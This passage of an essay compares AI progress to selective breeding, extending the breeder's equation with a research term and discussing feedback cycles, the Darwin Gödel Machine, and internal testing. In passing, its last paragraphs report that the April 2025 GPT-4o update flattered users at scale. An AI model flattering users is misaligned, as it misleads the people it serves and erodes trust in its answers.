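The objection to the whole comparison with animals is that AI lineages don't need many generations to improve, because developers design their changes. Genetic mutations are random with respect to what an animal needs, so a species improves only by producing many offspring and losing most of them. AI developers can study a failure, work out its cause and fix it in the next model, and they can put many improvements into one release. OpenAI's apparent two-year backlog fits this objection well.

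The objection can be added to the breeder's equation as a second term:

gain per year = i·r·σ/L + d

where d is the improvement that research would deliver each year at any release pace. Suppose selection gains 1 point per round over 6 rounds a year and research adds 8 points, for a total of 14. Doubling the rounds raises the total to 20, a gain of 43% instead of 100%. The larger d is, the less generation time matters. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the two terms separately for a real laboratory.

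Designers also need feedback, and they get it once per cycle. The Darwin Gödel Machine designs its changes too, with each parent analyzing its own failures before it proposes a feature, but it still has to test every change. Zhang and colleagues note that even an obviously useful addition, such as a tool for running tests, can confuse an agent if it was designed for a different setup. OpenAI's engineers tested each part of the April 2025 GPT-4o update separately, but the parts still combined badly. If researchers must see the result of one idea before they can choose the next, d depends on the length of the cycle.

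Both sides are partly right, because a laboratory has more than one cycle. Researchers can test an idea on a small model within days, long before the next release, so the pace of internal experiments probably affects progress more than the release interval does. But some problems appear only in a full-size model with millions of users, as the flattery did, and for those developers still have to wait for a release.
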